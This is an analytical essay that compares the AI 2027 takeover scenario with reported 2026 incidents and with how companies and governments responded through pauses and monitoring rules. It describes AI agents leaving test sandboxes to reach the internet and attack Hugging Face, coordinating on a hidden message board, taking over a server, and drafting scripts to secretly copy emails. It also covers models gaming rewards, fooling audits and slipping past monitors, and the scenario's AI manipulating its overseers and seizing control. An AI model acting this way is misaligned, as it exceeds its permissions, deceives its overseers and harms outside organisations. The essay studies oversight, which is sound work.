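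Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, suggested in the comments that OpenBrain's employees might catch a dishonest AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defence projects and comparing its answer with a list from human experts. They should be suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea that the experts found. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could already list the ten best ways to keep OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and would probably find that the company was doing none of them. He thought this would not persuade enough people that the company was dangerous.

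Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thought the comparison was unfair to the employees. He argued that if everyone at OpenBrain pressed its AIs for defences, they would have about as much influence over the AIs as the government and civil society together would have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a few worried junior employees whose leaders trusted Agent-5, so his answer to Davidson works only if the leaders already do.

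Buterin's most useful point may be about deterrence. He argued that an attack with a high chance of even partly failing would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. In 2030 Consensus-1 runs the world and kills people because they are in the way. Suppose its future is worth 1 if it leaves them alone and 1.01 if it removes them, and that it loses everything if the attack fails. It should attack only if

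(1 − chance of failure) × 1.01 > 1

which requires the chance of failure to be below about 1%. Even mediocre defences could then keep people alive. But they would not put people back in charge, so this would prevent the killing without undoing the loss of control.

### Rival companies and allied governments

A rival company with a safe AI would be the best source of the advisers and defences that Buterin wants. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the intelligence explosion. If the one-month gaps in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario are about right, the real industry looks better by that standard than the one in AI 2027.

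At least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo thought aligning it would set a company back by more than three months. Another participant added that even hundreds of companies would use similar methods and data, so their AIs might share the same faults. Davidson was more hopeful. He pointed out that building infrastructure and completing a takeover would take years, so a safe AI six months late might still arrive in time. The story fits his timeline, since two and a half years pass between Agent-5's deployment and the attack. There is less reason to think the rival would survive, because Kokotajlo imagines OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028.

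Allied governments can do less. They learn in October 2027 that America has been showing them obsolete models, and they demand a pause at their summits. They have some influence, because the White House wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China. But the President turns down a pause even when China offers one, so European anger alone would probably not have changed his mind. Later, their influence would depend on military strength, and Kokotajlo noted that a France with hack-proof power stations would still have to defeat Consensus-1's armies.

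Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, showing who would build the defences and when. A reader, shanzson, took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* and argued that AI 2027 may underestimate people's ability to coordinate.

### Where the replies assume the answer

Defenders of the scenario use four general replies against all of these objections. Each works for only part of the story.

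- **Speed.** Institutions can't keep up with research that advances by a year every week. If AI does not accelerate research that much, the reply fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment of takeoff.
- **Secrecy.** OpenBrain hides its best systems from the public, allies and most of the government. This explains why almost nobody outside objects before October 2027, but it can't explain the committee's vote, which happens after the leak.
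- **Fear of China.** This is the best explanation of the vote. It assumes that officials would see the danger of falling behind as greater than the danger of a misaligned AI, which they might not.
- **Control of evidence.** Agent-5 makes sure that the committee never sees anything that would make it stop. This assumes that Agent-5 is already far better than people at office politics, and it applies only from November.

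Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the last reply because they predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasive ability should stop at the human level, but the scenario in *AI 2027* may not require superhuman persuasion. An official who relies on Agent-5 gets better advice and outperforms rivals, so relying on it serves the official's interests, at least for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that if people have to approve everything an AI does, they will either rubber-stamp its decisions or lose out to less careful competitors.

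Their case is also stronger than replies about single institutions suggest, because only one check has to work. Suppose Congress, the courts, the public, allied governments and OpenBrain's own committee each had a 20% chance of stopping the company. If those chances were independent, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the time. In October 2027, though, all of them are reacting to the same leaked memo. If it doesn't persuade one of them to act, it probably won't persuade the others, so the combined chance could be much closer to 20%. For the same reason, better evidence could have persuaded all of them at once.

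### Which condition each safeguard helps with

The safeguards stop helping at different times in the race ending, as the table shows. The dates are approximate, and several depend on when Agent-5 gains influence.

| Safeguard | Condition | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and safety tests | Notice | October to November 2027, as the warning signs disappear and Agent-5 keeps alarming evidence from the committee |
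| Independent AI advisers | Notice | December 2027, unless officials already have them |
| Public anger and Congress | Decide | December 2027, when leading members of Congress start using Agent-5 |
| Allied pressure | Decide | Around December 2027, as the President's advisers come to rely on Agent-5 |
| Regulators and courts | Decide | Mid-2028, when the government waives its rules in the economic zones |
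| A rival company's safe AI | Succeed | During 2028, as competitors merge or fail |
| A cautious military | Succeed | 2028, when commanders accept autonomous weapons |
| Biological and computer defences | Succeed | Possibly never, but they protect lives and do not restore control |

The safeguards that help people notice the danger mostly fail first, which weakens the others. In early 2028, for example, a rival's safe AI is of little use to a President who sees nothing wrong with Agent-5. Slow adoption in industry outlasts most of these safeguards because factories take time to build, but the delay helps only if someone uses it.

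### The opposite criticism, that officials are too competent

Some readers think the scenario portrays the American government too favourably. A commenter on *AGI Probably Not 2027*, an online critique, agreed that the story shows some incompetence but found the executive branch's foresight implausible. The commenter admitted that anger about American tariffs might be affecting this judgement.

The slowdown ending needs that foresight most, to vet outside researchers quickly, merge rivals' computing power, and guard against abuse by the committee's own members.

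Narayanan and Kapoor have since given reasons to doubt that the government could do all this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by Knight Columbia in May 2026, they wrote that decades of accumulated veto points and procedures had "hobbled" the American state. They and their opponents both wanted transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but had yet to see concrete federal action. These points also weaken their earlier case that institutions would adapt in time.

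They noted that orders from the President are easier, citing the Defense Production Act as an example. The slowdown ending relies on the same law. Even a hobbled government might therefore be able to order OpenBrain to switch off Agent-4. It would have more trouble in the following months, when it had to judge whether Safer-1 and its successors were safe and keep a merged company under control.

Government incompetence would also make the race ending less plausible. In that ending, the White House catches the last Chinese spy, tightens chip exports and gets the robot zones running within months. A less competent government might slow the race by accident.

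The AI Futures Project does not expect much wisdom from the people in charge. In its reply, it says it wants to prepare for a world in which reckless visionaries run AI companies and institutions barely notice how fast AI is spreading. The scenario's Oversight Committee, which hears both sides and then votes, is more orderly than that. A more chaotic government might still switch Agent-4 off, perhaps because the President had quarrelled with OpenBrain's chief executive. But it would be less likely to keep Agent-4 off until January 2028, when the slowdown ending produces an aligned replacement.

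## What companies and governments did when AI agents broke rules in 2026

During 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, got into other organisations' computers while companies were training or testing the agents. The companies then had to choose whether to continue or stop, as OpenBrain's Oversight Committee does in October 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for between 11 days and several weeks. But that summer they paused only after agents had reached outsiders' systems, and OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs and let the tests continue.

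### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold the answers. OpenAI published the sequence of events in a technical report in August:

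- 12–13 May: During training, agents start leaving one another notes on a shared internal server, and the notes grow into a message board.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this activity.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and those on call advise that OpenAI does not need to stop the test.
- 5 July: The server has failed, and staff discover that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and spend two days on repairs.
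- 7 July: The hacking tests resume.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July.
- 19–20 July: OpenAI detects suspicious activity and concludes a day later that its own agents were probably responsible. It tells the public on 21 July.

OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and 55 days after its staff first saw agents using the message board. At OpenBrain's progress multiplier of 50, 55 days would bring about seven and a half years of research progress.

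OpenAI admits that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. In early July, the managers in charge of incidents either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. The people who might have ordered a stop had not noticed the danger, and others who had noticed part of it saw no reason to stop.

The repairs of early July are also evidence about whether an ordered stop works. The repairs kept the agents off the internet for about a day after the tests resumed. The agents were looking for test answers, not trying to survive or defeat OpenAI, and they found another way out because they kept trying.

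OpenAI says the safeguards it already had for its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied its monitoring to all of its research. A company can fix that kind of gap quickly. OpenBrain's problem in September 2027 is harder, because Agent-4 is much smarter than the AI that monitors it.

### Who found out first

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) pieces together the story from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and so learned that it was responsible for the attack.

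Other cases also came to light through something other than the company's own monitoring. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed this (MacDonald 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* dates those incidents from April onwards, so the earliest may have gone unnoticed for about three months. It also lists a Gemini model that breached three companies in May and an OpenAI agent that accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June.

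On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the institute gets no early access to Agent-3.

Outside investigators saw too little of the Hugging Face case, given its importance. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the 27 June decision to let the test continue and the 5 July discovery. The public knows about both from OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI had an interest in how they looked.

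Testing before release did not help much either. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In August it had suggested that the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to pass a test. Neither cause requires the models to have been plotting against the company. An AI like Agent-4, which knows what the auditors are looking for, should pass the same audits more easily.

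The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of those cases are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI noticed a problem and carried on.

### What the companies stopped

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 18 August the company was still holding back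 its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

Anthropic stopped letting outside organisations run hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026) pointed out that it was the second leading company to reveal such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that most of the training had resumed and that some high-risk tasks were waiting for human review.

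OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the pause also covered internal use of the company's most advanced models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed work on 1 October after fixing them.

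The September pause is the closest real match for what OpenBrain's safety team requests, which is to end all internal use of Agent-4. It lasted 11 days, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

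Both companies had also chosen to slow down before any of these incidents became public. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats to its answers. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the tasks. This is much better than OpenBrain's response in October 2027 of the race ending, when the company trains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, because going back removes the behaviour without teaching the model to hide it.

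In an early slowdown, OpenAI paused its hacking tests for two days in July. Anthropic's next slowdown was longer. By spring its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to conceal its thinking. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, much as OpenBrain's executives dismiss the probes in AI 2027.

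### A rule that favours stopping

Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity if its monitors raise an urgent alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had treated continuing as the default. The new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In the AI 2027 race ending, OpenBrain uses a much smaller share of computing power for monitoring and might check only about a tenth of what Agent-4 does.

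A rule like this might not have stopped Agent-4. It applies when an AI has probably crossed a critical security boundary, and Agent-4 had crossed none that anyone could see. The safety team's evidence was that Agent-4 did its alignment work suspiciously badly. The rule is also slow by the standards of 2027, because staff may take up to an hour to receive and judge an alert, and each copy of Agent-4 could do about 50 hours of thinking in that time.

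The table sets the decisions of 2026 beside the scenario's vote.

| Case | Evidence | Time to notice | Decision | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model in training gamed its rewards | About three days of training | Return to an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April | Too many flawed training tasks to check | Built up over months | Freeze changes to the tasks | About a month |
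| OpenAI, 27 June | Security alert linked to a hacking test | An alert during the activity | Let the test continue | No pause |
| OpenAI, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | A week after it ended | Pause some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, July | Claude got into three organisations' systems | About three months for the earliest | Pause hacking tests and risky training | Several weeks |
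| OpenAI, September | A model gained limited internet access | Within the month | Pause training and internal use of top models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Does not apply | Delay training the next model | At least six weeks planned |
| OpenBrain, October 2027 | Noise test, probes and a leaked memo | About a month from memo to vote | Keep using Agent-4 | No pause |

### A delay with no incident behind it

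On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), so the delay is the strongest example of a company deciding to slow down before anyone has been harmed.

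Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's security progress by January.

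He also introduced a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the field before using it for research that makes later models more capable. UA.News' Chinese edition reports that he wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. If OpenBrain had finished Agent-4 at the beginning of September 2027, a 90-day wait would have stopped it from designing Agent-5 until the end of November. A 14-day wait would have ended weeks before the committee met.

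The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it would cost OpenBrain. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that slowing down is good for AI companies because each new model costs much more than the last, and investors can see a clearer path to profit without an endless race. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed with the calls to slow down. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors.

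The delay may still be sincere, but it is a weaker test than the October vote, in which OpenBrain's leaders stand to lose by stopping.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had safeguards for one level before moving to the next, starting with proof that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenBrain could not have passed that check after it gave up readable reasoning in March 2027. Altman and Brockman did not specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

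### Support for slowing down, and the President's answer

By August, AI company employees had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the letter as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. He also wrote that people grew far more alarmed as they learned how long OpenAI's agents had shared a message board. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's worried staff have no public campaign to join, and their concerns reach the public through a leak.

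On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) called this startling because they "rarely agree on anything". Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk supported him. Eight days later OpenAI began its second pause, but it did so because of the model that had reached the internet.

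Companies found it easier to agree in public than to act together. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei concluded that voluntary steps were not enough and that only a law would make every company comply. He wants Congress to require outside audits and let a regulator block dangerous models.

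President Donald Trump was sceptical of slowing down AI development. He said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but also that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI, short for superintelligence, is his preferred name for AI. His position resembles that of the fictional President, who worries about AI but turns down a pause. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

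In 2026 the companies were more willing to slow down than the White House. AI 2027 depicts the two sides encouraging each other to keep going. If a real committee included both, as OpenBrain's does in the scenario, the government's members might be the ones voting to continue.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements side by side. The statements match closely, except that only the American one calls the technology superintelligence.

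The announcement came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It is already more than the governments in *AI 2027* achieve before the vote, since Chinese approaches to the Americans in August 2027 come to nothing. Under these statements, a government would report an incident to the other side but would have no duty to stop the research that caused it. The diplomats in *AI 2027* at least discuss a joint halt.

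In November Trump and Xi also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, but neither government included it in a written statement. An unwritten promise would be easy to abandon in a crisis like the scenario's 2028 arms race.

### How closely these cases match the October vote

The committee's evidence in AI 2027 is ambiguous, whereas most of the 2026 pauses followed clear evidence. Hugging Face had been attacked, and OpenAI could read what its agents had written to one another. The 27 June decision is a better comparison because the staff on call had a warning but no victim. They let the test continue.

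Invented figures show how much the decision to let the June test continue could change a reader's view. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that AI companies reliably stop when they should. Suppose also that a reliable company would pause after a public break-in 95% of the time and an unreliable one 70% of the time, since even a careless company has to respond to a scandal. The summer's pauses would then raise the reader's estimate to about 58%. If a reliable company would have let the June test continue 30% of the time and an unreliable one 70% of the time, that decision would lower the estimate from 58% to about 37%.

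The staff on call had only part of the information, however, and they were not setting company policy. If a reliable company would have made the same mistake half the time, the estimate would end at 49%, almost where it started. Anthropic's February decision points the other way. Anthropic acted on subtle signs, though it gave up only three days of training, whereas the committee would have had to give up Agent-4.

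OpenAI disclosed a more ambiguous case on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions, but was still unsure weeks later.

The agents of 2026 also did little to hide from the people in charge, at least compared with Agent-4. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, even though the agents wrote their plans on a message board and made a server fail. An AI that concealed its goals would leave fewer signs and make it easier for a company to excuse not acting. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major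 warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

OpenAI and Anthropic paused even though American companies were close behind one another, but competition from China was weaker than in the scenario. Chinese companies were about six to seven months behind, by ChinaTalk's estimate, while DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. OpenAI's two-week pause would use up about 7% of the real gap and nearly a quarter of OpenBrain's. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the real gap and more than two-thirds of OpenBrain's. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has no aligned replacement for Agent-4 until about three months after the vote, which is longer than its whole lead.
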